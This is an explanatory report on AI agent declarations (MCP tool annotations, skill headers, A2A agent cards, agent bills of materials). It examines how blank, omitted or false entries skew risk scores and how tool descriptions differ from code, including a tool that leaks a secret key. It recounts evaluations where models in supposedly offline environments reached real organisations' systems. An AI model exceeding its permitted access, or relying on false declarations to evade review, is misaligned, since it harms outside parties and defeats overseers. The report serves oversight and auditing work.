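# Incomplete and Inaccurate Declarations in AI Agent Transparency

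## What AI agents declare, and who relies on it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions with little step-by-step direction from a person. One agent may search a mailbox and answer the messages in it, while another writes code, runs it and publishes the result. What an agent can do depends largely on what its builders have connected it to, and outsiders cannot see those connections. Developers and operators therefore publish declarations, which are statements, usually machine-readable, of what an agent or one of its parts can do, reach or record. The declarer, the person or organisation that writes the declaration, is usually also the developer or operator of the thing described. Other people and programs rely on the declaration when they install a tool, skip a warning, hand over a task or approve a purchase. None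 of the formats described below forces an entry to be complete or true.

### How an agent gets its power to act

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more directly it acts in the world, towards distant goals and with little human intervention. The paper does not count a language model on its own as an agent, since it only turns text into more text. A model becomes more of an agent when developers add scaffolding, the paper's term for the prompts, memory, planning routines and tool connections that organise calls to the model.

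A company might use an agent to handle invoices from its suppliers. The agent has tools, which are functions or outside services that the model can invoke. The model produces a structured request, the surrounding program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. One tool reads the accounts mailbox and another drafts payments in the finance system. Each tool needs a credential, which is a key, token or account that the mail server or finance system accepts as authority for the request. A credential's scope is the set of resources and operations it gives access to, and this can be much wider than the job requires. A token that lets the agent draft a payment may also give it access to the payroll. Memory carries information from one task to the next, so a bank account number that the agent picked up from an email in March can end up on a payment in June. An approval gate is a step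 at which a person must consent before an action goes ahead. Logs record what the agent did so that people can reconstruct it later.

Two invoice agents built on the same model can differ in all these respects, so a customer learns little about an agent from the model's name or its pre-release test scores. Chan and colleagues note that users and deployers (the organisations that run agents and offer them to users) keep adding tools and restructuring the calls long after testing ends.

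### The early case for visibility

In 2024, when agents still failed at some simple tasks, Chan and colleagues argued that society would need visibility into AI agents, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom they are used. An agent can take several consequential actions before anyone notices the first. It can also start other agents, and investigators lacked methods for detecting when it had done so. Some harms, such as bias in hiring, may show up only across many cases.

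Three proposed measures are agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows that an interaction involves an agent, or which agent it involves. In a request to a web service, it could be a single extra header. Real-time monitoring automatically checks activity as it happens, so that the deployer can stop a forbidden action, and it requires no stored history. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. The deployer is well placed to keep these logs because everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through the deployer's systems, whereas the provider of a single tool sees only the requests to that tool.

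Chan and colleagues would attach an "agent card" to the identifier, listing the underlying system's test results and past incidents, the particular agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind the agent. A tool provider could then refuse agents that fall short of its security standards. A regulator who heard of a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. The proposal did not recommend immediate adoption, partly for privacy reasons, since a detailed account of what an agent does can reveal a lot about its user.

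A card is a written description of an agent, so its reliability depends on the writer's knowledge and honesty, whereas monitoring and logs are based on the agent's behaviour. Since 2024, companies and standards groups have settled on formats for describing single tools, packaged skills and whole agents, and have begun work on inventories of everything an agent contains.

### Tools and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a server offer tools to an AI application, called the client. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Under MCP's tools specification, the server's developer gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary prose and a schema for the inputs it accepts. A display title, an output schema and annotations are optional.

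The main reader of a tool's description is the language model. MCP tools are designed to be "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them automatically based on the context and the user's request. The description, which the server's developer writes, therefore helps determine which tool the agent picks and what it uses the tool for. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the application show which tools the model can see.

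A server's list of tools can also vary between callers and over time. The server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, so an auditor and an agent with different accounts can receive different but correct lists from the same server. Since the July release, a server can also specify how long clients can reuse a stored copy of the list.

Tool annotations are short labels for software to act on. Apart from the display title there are four, each a yes-or-no value. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) set out their meaning in a post in March:

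| Annotation | Question it answers | Value if the server sets none | What a client may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes | If yes, show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
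| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes | If yes, treat the output with suspicion |

When the project first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked how a client could use a flag that it had no reason to trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Under the compromise the project adopted, every annotation is a hint, clients must treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and the makers of each client decide how much weight to give it. The rule does not define a trusted server, and according to the March post, most clients trust any server that somebody has installed. A user who installs a server for one function therefore leads these clients to trust all of its annotations.

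An agent skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads and follows with the access it already has. The main file opens with a header, for which Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only two entries: a name, and a description of at most 1,024 characters that should cover what the skill does and when to use it. One example in the specification reads "Extract PDF text, fill forms, merge files. Use when handling PDFs." At startup, the agent loads these two entries for every skill it has. It loads a skill's full instructions only after the model judges from the description that the skill suits the task, and it opens the scripts only when a step requires them. The model therefore chooses a skill before seeing its code. A validation program that accompanies the format checks that the header is well formed and follows the naming rules, but not that the description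 is true.

### Agent cards

MCP connects an agent to its tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other, including agents from different companies. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

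The operator of an A2A agent publishes its agent card as a file at a fixed path on the operator's web domain. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, description and version, the interfaces through which others can reach it, its protocol capabilities, the types of input and output it handles, and its skills. These skills are named abilities, unrelated to skill folders. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference page for the format, describes them as "largely a descriptive concept", a set of behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed.

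Another agent fetches the card, finds an ability that fits its task and delegates the task, with whatever data the task needs, without a person having to broker the exchange. Under one principle in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities and do not have to share their plans or the workings of their tools. Companies can therefore connect agents without opening their systems to each other, but the delegating agent learns little about how the other agent will do the work. It can learn from the standard entries that a remote agent handles invoices, but not which tokens that agent holds or whether a person approves its payments. Chan and colleagues envisaged a card that would list an agent's tools, permissions and incident history. The card A2A has standardised is closer to a brief description of who the agent is and what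 it does, and signing it is optional.

### Bills of materials

Security teams used software inventories long before AI agents existed. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal record of the components in a piece of software and the supply-chain relationships among them. The vendor supplies it, and the customer's security team uses it, for example, to check which of its products contain a widely used library after researchers find a flaw in that library. An AI bill of materials extends the record to models and datasets. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, expect it to help buyers too, because vendors have a reason to avoid poor components when customers can compare their origin and quality.

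Software bills of materials have had a baseline since 2021, when a US government agency published a list of minimum elements, but there is no accepted baseline for AI systems yet. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have published 48 fields as minimum elements for AI, but Friedman and Leiserson point out that the same document describes them as "not mandatory". A customer who receives a thin AI bill of materials therefore has no agreed standard for calling it incomplete.

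An agent bill of materials (agent BOM) is a structured inventory of an agent's tools, permissions, memory, credentials, approval steps and logs. Existing drafts cover different parts of this inventory. *Inspect with AgBOM*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, covers software packages, models, knowledge sources, memory, tools, and the agent cards and MCP servers that the agent has found. It calls for an update whenever one of these changes. It builds on three existing inventory formats; OWASP has a working draft for one and is looking for volunteers for the other two. For each tool, it lists the name, description, scheme and endpoint. The published table has no entries for the scope of the agent's credentials, approval gates or logs, which *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes to add. An inventory program that fills in a tool's description by querying an MCP server will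 also copy any mistakes the server's developer made in it.

The developer or operator probably writes an agent BOM, since nobody else can readily list the parts. Security reviewers use it to decide whether the agent may connect to live systems and under what conditions, and investigators consult it after an incident.

### Three kinds of error

Here is an agent BOM, much shortened, for the invoice agent. The layout is invented and follows no single standard.

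```yaml
agent: invoice-assistant
purpose: Read supplier invoices and draft payments
tools:
  - read_mailbox
  - draft_payment
credential_scope: unknown
logs: all tool calls
```

In fact, the agent has a third tool, which sends payments. The agent's token gives it access to the whole finance system, and its log covers the mailbox but leaves out every payment call.

The entry for credential scope is a blank field, one the declarer has left empty or, as here, marked unknown. A reviewer can see that something is missing and can ask the developer, refuse the agent or assume the worst about the token. The list of tools contains a silent omission, an item left out of a list that looks complete. The reader has no reason to ask about it, since a list of two tools looks the same whether the agent has two or three. The entry for logs is a false entry, one that is filled in and wrong. The declarer may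 have lied or made a mistake, or the entry may have been true until a developer routed payment calls around the logging code. The reader can detect only the blank field from the document alone. Somebody could test the false entry by drafting a payment and looking for it in the log, but with a silent omission the reader does not know what to test.

The format affects which of these errors a reader faces. A missing MCP annotation counts as a blank field because the standard defines what its absence means. A skill's header has an optional entry for requirements such as network access, but according to the specification, most skills do not need this entry. If it is missing, the reader cannot tell whether the skill's scripts stay offline or the author forgot to declare that they use the network. The standard entries in an A2A card do not include a list of tools. Readers who know the format will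 look for that information elsewhere, but others may assume that the listed skills cover everything the agent can do.

### Permissions and records

An agent's declaration does not determine its permissions. The invoice agent can send payments because the finance system accepts its token for that operation, and editing the agent BOM does not change that. If the finance department replaces the token with one that is good only for drafts, the agent can no longer send payments, whatever the BOM lists. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol similarly distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which are enforced. They add that a label that is useful only if true should be a contract, enforced by access control or by the software that runs the tool. According to the documentation of the software company Storyteq, a separate key governs which tools its agents may use, and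 developers should not expect to find tools or permissions in the agent card.

The "allowed-tools" entry in a skill's header, which Agent Skills still marks as experimental, can act as a permission as well as a declaration. A skill's author can use it to list tools that count as pre-approved, and an agent that supports the entry may then run those tools without asking the user.

Unlike a declaration, which states what somebody expected or claimed, a record shows what happened. The Model Context Protocol leaves most record-keeping to the application. Its tools specification recommends that clients log tool use for audit purposes, and its July 2026 release deprecated the protocol's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least another year. Who writes the record matters as much as whether one exists. The invoice agent's log contains no payments, but the finance system's own ledger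 lists every payment. The ledger is an independent record, meaning a log written by a system that the agent does not control. An auditor who compared it with the agent BOM would find payments that neither of the two declared tools could have sent, but only after the money had left the account.

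## How a missing or false entry changes a risk assessment

A reviewer can read a single agent BOM line by line, but a company with hundreds of agents will probably use a program for the first sorting, and that program accepts every entry as given. AgentRiskBOM, the format that Dutta and Moharir proposed in June 2026, includes such programs. A reader can use them to trace an error from one line of a declaration to the resulting score and safeguards.

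### From entries to safeguards

An AgentRiskBOM file has ten groups of fields:

| Field group | What the declarer enters |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, importance to the business |
| Model | Provider, model, version, hosting, link to an AI bill of materials |
| Prompt policy | Fingerprints of the prompts, control over changes to them, trusted inputs |
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects and risk tier of each tool |
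| Memory and data | Document sources, sensitivity of the data, retention period |
| Orchestration | Framework, step limit, code, browser and network access, isolation |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, highest tool tier, approval gates, emergency stop |
| Inter-agent links | Delegation, shared memory, how identity passes between agents |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and memory writes |
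| Provenance | Origin of the file, date, code version, signature, links to other inventories |

For software packages and training data, the file refers to existing bills of materials instead of repeating their contents. A declarer may mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another document. Dutta and Moharir allow this because they expect that a format requiring full disclosure of proprietary prompts or raw credentials would fail in practice.

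A scoring program reduces the file to six inputs and combines them into a score out of 100. The inputs are autonomy level, the highest risk tier among the agent's tools, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory persistence and governance weakness. Governance weakness rises when a high-risk tool has no approval gate, when logs or an emergency stop are missing, when nobody controls changes to the prompts, or when credentials are broader than they should be. The paper doesn't give the weights or explain how the program treats fields marked unknown, and that treatment can change a score by tens of points.

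Another program compares two versions of the file. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent connects a tool that sends payments. The agent can now move money, though its model, application code and list of software packages may all be unchanged. Dutta and Moharir call such a change "authority drift". The comparison flags new tools, wider permissions, disabled logs and missing approval gates, and a company can run it automatically before each release.

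Fixed rules then map risks to controls. An agent with high autonomy and high-risk tools (tiers T4 or T5) needs human approval, an emergency stop, tamper-resistant logs and least privilege (credentials that cover only what the job requires). An agent that communicates with outsiders should have to get approval before it sends anything, and should have a list of permitted domains.

All these programs rely solely on the file. If the declarer leaves out the payment tool, the highest tool tier comes out too low, the score falls, and the rule that would have required human approval never applies. The error can also affect later investigations. Dutta and Moharir suggest that investigators use the file as a baseline for whether an agent had the authority to cause a particular harm. Investigators looking into a fraudulent payment might rule out the invoice agent because its file lists no payment tool.

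### The evaluation

Dutta and Moharir tested the format on 13 documented open-source agents, including AutoGPT, OpenHands and CrewAI. Some write code, some answer questions from documents they retrieve, and others are systems of several cooperating agents. All 13 files passed the format's validation program. The mean risk score was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest at 71.0. Seven agents combined an autonomy level of at least A3 with a tool of at least tier T4. Dutta and Moharir treat this combination as a reason to review those agents first, not as a judgment of their safety.

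Dutta and Moharir's test used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as credential misuse, memory leakage and unsafe external action. To measure what they call visibility, they listed the fields a reviewer would need in order to notice that each category of risk applies. For credential misuse, these fields are the scope of the credentials, how the agent stores them, how often they change and whether they follow least privilege. The main result was that AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 10.5% for a view based on a software bill of materials and 20.9% for one based on an AI bill of materials.

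The older formats do have this gap. A list of software packages can show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent may send an email without asking. The size of the gap is less informative, since the same two people designed AgentRiskBOM and chose which fields count. They also compared the formats on 16 capabilities, and AgentRiskBOM scored 14, while software, AI and machine-learning bills of materials scored between 1 and 2. AgentRiskBOM fully covers 13 capabilities that the other three formats do not cover at all.

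A risk counts as visible in this sense if the format has a field for the relevant information. A file for the invoice agent would have a field for credential scope, so credential misuse would count as visible even if the declarer had entered "payment drafts only" for a token that gives access to the whole finance system. The 100% therefore describes what the form covers and doesn't measure how often declarers fill it in correctly.

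To test version comparison, Dutta and Moharir made up to three random changes to each of the 13 files. The 33 changes added tools, raised autonomy levels, switched off logging or removed approval gates. The program found all 33 and assigned each to the correct type. That is roughly the result to expect from a program that compares two structured files field by field, and Dutta and Moharir claim only that it detects every change the format represents. But they edited the declarations directly. When a real agent changes, somebody has to update its file. If the developer connects the payment tool and leaves the file alone, the old and new versions are identical and the comparison finds nothing.

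To check the risk score, Dutta and Moharir built a second scorer with different weights. The two scorers ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order), but gave the same label, such as Moderate or High, to only six of the 13 agents (46%). Dutta and Moharir conclude that the labels need calibration, ideally with human security reviewers, and that the score is better suited to sorting agents than to certifying them. A company that barred every agent labeled High would bar different agents depending on which scorer it used. Even if the scorers agreed more closely, the scores could still be wrong, because both scorers use the same file and a false entry would distort both results.

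A separate auditability score estimates whether investigators could reconstruct an incident. It combines entries on logging, log retention, tamper resistance, prompt changes, tool descriptions and provenance. Of the three groups, coding agents had the highest average, 34.6 out of 100, and retrieval agents had the lowest, 21.0. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that many agents have considerable authority without enough records to explain later what they did. That may well be true, but thin documentation could also have lowered the scores, and falsely declaring complete logs would have raised an agent's score. None of the paper's experiments compares a file with the behaviour of a running agent.

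Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format works only if declarers describe their agents correctly. "Incomplete artifacts can obscure risk, as with any transparency mechanism," they write. They add that the file is useful because it gives reviewers something concrete to validate, while attestation, monitoring and incident response provide assurance around it. This argument is convincing for false entries but less so for undisclosed omissions, which give reviewers nothing to validate.

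### Scoring the invoice agent

An invented rule, much simpler than one a company would use, shows how far errors can move a score. It rates each of AgentRiskBOM's six inputs from 0 to 5, adds up the ratings and scales the total to 100:

score = 100 × (sum of the six ratings) ÷ 30

Suppose a reviewer asks about the "unknown" credential scope in the invoice agent's BOM, and the declarer replaces it with "payment drafts only". The document now has no blank fields, but the new entry is false. The payment tool is still missing from the list, and the logs are still wrongly listed as covering all tool calls.

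| Input | As declared | As it is | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | |
| Highest tool tier | 2 | 5 | An undeclared tool sends payments |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 3 | |
| External exposure | 1 | 4 | Payments go to outside bank accounts |
| Memory persistence | 1 | 1 | |
| Governance weakness | 1 | 4 | The token is too broad and the log omits payments |
| **Total** | **11** | **20** | |
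| **Score** | **36.7** | **66.7** | |

The errors take 30 points off the score. The silent omission accounts for 20 of them, because leaving out one tool lowers both the tool tier and the external exposure. The false entries about credentials and logs account for the other 10. If the company sends every agent with a score above 50 to a human reviewer, this agent goes live without human review. If the ratings also matched the levels in the paper, the declaration would wrongly place the agent outside the group that Dutta and Moharir would review first.

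### Three rules for blank fields

Now suppose that a more cautious declarer leaves tool tier, external exposure and governance weakness blank. The three remaining ratings are 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 7. The score depends on what the program does with the blanks:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count each blank as 0 | 7 ÷ 30 | 23.3 |
| Drop the blanks and rescale | 7 ÷ 15 | 46.7 |
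| Count each blank as 5 | (7 + 15) ÷ 30 | 73.3 |

Counting blanks as zero makes an agent look safer the less its declarer discloses. The incomplete declaration scores 23.3, which is lower than the false one. A programmer can introduce this rule by accident, since a program that adds up the ratings it finds will treat a missing rating as zero.

Dropping the blanks amounts to assuming that the missing ratings equal the average of the others, here about 2.3. A declarer can therefore lower the score by leaving out any input that is riskier than the average of the rest. All three inputs left blank for the invoice agent are riskier than that average.

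If the program counts each blank as the worst case, the score is 73.3, somewhat above the true value of 66.7. As long as the other entries are correct, this rule cannot understate the risk. MCP's default values for missing tool annotations follow the same approach. However, the rule makes some harmless agents look dangerous. Three blanks can raise the score by as much as 50 points, so a reviewer may have to examine an agent only because its developer did not know the answers.

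A reviewer could also calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. For the incomplete declaration, these are 23.3 and 73.3, and the width of that range shows how much the reviewer has yet to find out. The instructions for agent-bom, an open-source scanner listed in the software directory Glama, similarly advise users to read gaps in coverage alongside the verdict, because "incomplete evidence is not a clean assessment".

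The false declaration has no blanks, so all three rules give it the same score of 36.7, which is 30 points too low. The worst-case rule may encourage false entries if nobody checks them. Replacing the three blanks with true ratings lowers the score from 73.3 to 66.7, but replacing them with the false ratings lowers it to 36.7.

AgentRiskBOM allows two other markings, "not applicable" and "inherited". "Not applicable" is a claim about the agent, and it can be wrong. If the declarer marks the memory fields as not applicable but the agent keeps data between tasks, the entry is false, although a program might skip it as harmless. "Inherited" refers the reader to another document, which may itself be blank or out of date.

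A worst-case rule covers blank fields but not silent omissions or false entries, because nothing in the document triggers it. A format could reduce this problem by asking declarers to confirm that their list of tools is complete. A declarer who declined would leave a blank that the rule could penalise. If a declarer wrongly confirmed it, the score would be just as wrong, but it would be easier to hold them accountable for a specific false statement than for an omission.

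### Test environments described as offline

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the effects of a false statement of this kind. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it had an open connection, and models reached the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection until a review in July.

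The statement was a mistaken entry about external exposure. Under the illustrative rule, a reviewer who relied on it would have rated exposure at 0, and a worst-case rule for blanks would not have changed that. The false description of the network also made the lack of other safeguards matter more. Anthropic ran these tests without the misuse filters and monitoring it normally applies to released models, in order to measure what the models could do. It notes that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

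In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In September, it reported that its automated search had missed other runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Readers could not have told from the size of the July collection that any runs were missing. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for traces of a connection, such as public internet addresses, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

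The false statement is only part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that faults in the models' own reasoning and conduct also contributed. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

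Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration had given models access to the public internet in tests that Irregular meant to be isolated. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Meta and Google have also acknowledged incidents, and that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure when he discussed the error in November.

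Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it plans to agree on and document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. It also intends to recheck tests before each run, partly because somebody may register a real website under a name that a test uses for a fictional company. A statement that the company does not exist can then become false without anyone editing it.

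Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems. Woodward, a professor quoted by the news site The Record, thought this was probably true as intended but could mislead because of where it appeared in the report. The statement covers the AI companies that hired Irregular, not the outside organisations whose systems the models reached. A reader of an agent BOM can make a similar mistake by assuming that a correct entry about one system applies to every system.

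In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies.

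## Tool descriptions that do not match the code

Many MCP servers are open source, so outsiders can check a tool's description more easily than most other declarations, by comparing it with the code that runs when an agent calls the tool. Several research groups did this in 2026 for thousands of tools and skills, mostly with the help of language models. All of them found many mismatches, but their figures differ widely, partly because they counted different things.

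### How an agent chooses a tool

The model chooses among MCP tools based on their names, descriptions and input schemas. It does not receive the code that runs when it calls a tool, and the tool's output may not show everything the code did. For example, a correct weather forecast does not show whether the server also stored the user's location.

The wording of a server's description strongly affects whether models choose it. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which several servers offered the same function and one had a description that met the paper's quality standard. Models chose that server 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. The standard includes accuracy, but a model that cannot see the code can only judge whether a description sounds accurate, so a well-written false description would probably gain much the same advantage.

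Wang and colleagues also found wrong explanations of input parameters on 3,449 of the 10,831 servers they examined. Such an error can lead an agent to call the right tool with the wrong values.

### A definition and seven subtypes

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define the problem formally. They treat a tool T as a pair (D, C), where D is everything the model can see about the tool, including its name and schema, and C is the code. The definition uses four more symbols:

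- Φclaim is the function that the description claims or implies.
- Φact is the function that the code performs.
- Ψclaim is the set of side effects that the description discloses, such as changes to files or transfers of data.
- Ψact is the set of side effects that the code produces.

A tool has a description-code inconsistency (DCI) under this condition:

DCI(T) = (Φclaim ≠ Φact) or (Ψact ⊈ Ψclaim)

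A tool's claimed function has to match its actual function exactly, so a developer can err by claiming too much or too little. The rule for side effects is looser, because the developer only has to disclose all actual effects. A tool that never writes to disk still counts as consistent if the developer warns that it may.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate all of them with a file-search tool:

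| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name." | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
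| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name." | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name." | Gives every user full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name." | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

When a tool has undeclared functions or side effects, its description omits them with no sign that anything is missing. A description that overclaims or misclaims functions is false. An ambiguous description is closer to a blank field, because a careful reader can see that "process" could mean almost anything, and so can tell that information is missing.

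The definition doesn't specify how much detail a description needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves the user's queries and reports them to an analytics service. The developer may regard this as routine, but the user would probably want to know. But a description that listed every log entry and temporary file would be too long to be useful. Somebody has to decide which effects are worth mentioning, and in the large measurement that followed, a language model made that decision.

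### How DCIChecker works

DCIChecker, the detector that Shi and colleagues built, first searches a Python server's source code for the four usual ways of registering a tool. It then extracts each tool's name, schema, description and entry function, the one that runs first when an agent calls the tool. When developers don't write a description explicitly, MCP's Python software kit copies the function's docstring, a note in the code that programmers normally write for each other.

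The program then follows calls from the entry function to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and puts their source code into one bundle. It skips common utility libraries, such as those for arithmetic or date handling. It also makes a separate list of sensitive operations, including network requests, file deletions and the reading of environment variables, where servers often keep their keys. The list includes any fixed web addresses that the code uses for requests.

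Three levels of calls cover most of a typical project. For about 85% of the tools that Shi and colleagues analysed, local calls ended within two levels. Of the calls that went beyond the third level, only 4.7% led to more of the project's own code, and 43.3% led to outside libraries. DCIChecker doesn't collect the code of those libraries, so the model has to infer what a library does from the call.

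Next, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the description with the bundle. DCIChecker uses two prompts, one asking whether the description and code are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent, because models' answers tend to follow the way a question is framed. Both prompts list the seven subtypes and ask for a reason.

If both answers agree, including on the subtype, DCIChecker accepts the result. Otherwise, it gives the model both arguments in an arbitration prompt, with instructions to review the code and description independently before considering either argument and to ignore trivial differences.

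Shi and colleagues tested these steps on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand. They report precision, the share of flagged tools that really are inconsistent, and recall, the share of inconsistent tools that the program flags:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only whether the tool is consistent | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Ask only whether the tool is inconsistent | 78.80% | 100% |
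| Ask both and arbitrate | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The prompt's framing strongly affected the model's answers. When the prompt asked about consistency, the model missed more than half of the inconsistent tools. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so arbitration decided more than a third of the results.

In another test, the team altered descriptions or code to create 40 examples of each of the seven subtypes. DCIChecker found 263 of the 280 inconsistencies. It did worst on ambiguous descriptions, finding 26 of 40. Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, flagged only five of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-labelled set. It searches for insecure code, and a securely written tool can still do something other than what its developer described.

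### Results for 2,214 servers

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 Python servers from several MCP marketplaces and extracted 19,200 tools. Of these, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to compare. The program flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of all the tools (the figure the paper emphasises) or 11.2% of those with a description. The higher figure is the better measure of how often descriptions are wrong, because the lower one includes tools with no description as if they had passed.

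When a tool's description is missing, an agent has to guess what the tool does from its name and schema. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers don't realise where the software kit gets its descriptions. If a developer writes neither a description nor a docstring, the server publishes the tool with a blank description.

Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers, or 35% of the total, but just 183 servers, those with three or more inconsistent tools, accounted for 60% of all cases. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common subtype of inconsistency, perhaps because developers reused the same templates and habits. A reviewer who finds one bad description therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools for the same error.

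Overclaimed functions were the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools. The true share of undeclared side effects may be higher, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main subtype, and some tools have both a wrong function and an undeclared side effect.

### Three real cases

One tool submits orders to the MAX exchange. Its description includes the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code lacks this safeguard and sends the order straight to the exchange. An agent that relies on the description could call the tool just to prepare an order, expecting the user to be able to cancel it. The client might show its own approval prompt, but this server does not ensure that it will.

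A second tool has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (software that reads text from images), but its code uploads the PDF to an outside service. Shi and colleagues read the description as a claim that the conversion happens locally. The developer may have meant only that the file starts out on the user's computer. Either way, the description doesn't disclose the upload, so a user could unknowingly send a confidential contract to another company.

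The third tool is supposed to echo a message, but it returns the message followed by the value of SECRET_KEY, an environment variable on the server. This could be a leftover from a programmer's test or a deliberate way to steal a key. Shi and colleagues avoid attributing malice to individual maintainers. They also did not run third-party tools against live systems, so these cases show what the code would do, not actual losses.

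### Testing the recall figure

DCIChecker's recall of 97.46% depends on how Shi and colleagues chose the 400 tools. They randomly selected 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 it had not. Two members of the team checked each tool, and a third researcher resolved disagreements. Eight flagged tools were consistent, and five unflagged tools were inconsistent. The sample therefore contained 197 inconsistent tools, of which DCIChecker had flagged 192.

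This calculation gives flagged and unflagged tools equal weight. In the full set, unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so the five misses represent many more tools than the sample suggests. The estimates in the last row below are not in the paper, but follow from its published counts if the draws were random:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in the full set | 1,907 | 15,123 | 17,030 |
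| Tools checked by hand | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Inconsistent among those checked | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) | 197 |
| Estimated inconsistent in the full set | 1,831 | 378 | 2,209 |

On these estimates, DCIChecker found 1,831 of 2,209 inconsistent tools, a recall of about 83%. About 13% of the described tools would be inconsistent, compared with the 11.2% that DCIChecker flagged. Precision stays at 96% because it is calculated only from the flagged tools.

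The revised recall is based on five misses among 200 unflagged tools. A standard 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which would put recall between 68% and 94% and the share of inconsistent tools between 11.5% and 16%. Checking more unflagged tools would narrow these ranges. For now, a company that uses DCIChecker can expect it to miss perhaps one inconsistent tool in six.

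The company could miss fewer tools by asking only whether each one is inconsistent. In the sample, this check flagged all 197 inconsistent tools, including the five that arbitration then dismissed, but it also wrongly flagged 53 consistent ones. With the same weighting, it would flag around 5,700 tools in the full set, more than half of them wrongly.

### MCPDiff and the documents people read

*Don’t believe everything you read* (Li, Ma et al., 2026), an earlier and larger study, examined 10,240 servers written in several programming languages, using a program called MCPDiff. MCPDiff traces chains of function calls through a server's code, and a language model summarises what each chain does. The model also lists the features described in the README and similar documents. MCPDiff then converts both sets of features into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates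 how many of the code's features have a counterpart in the documents.

The program found a full match for 5,303 servers, a match of 80% to 100% for another 3,544, a partial match of 40% to 80% for 1,079, and a match below 40% for 314. Li and colleagues regard the last two groups, about 13% of the servers, as a security concern.

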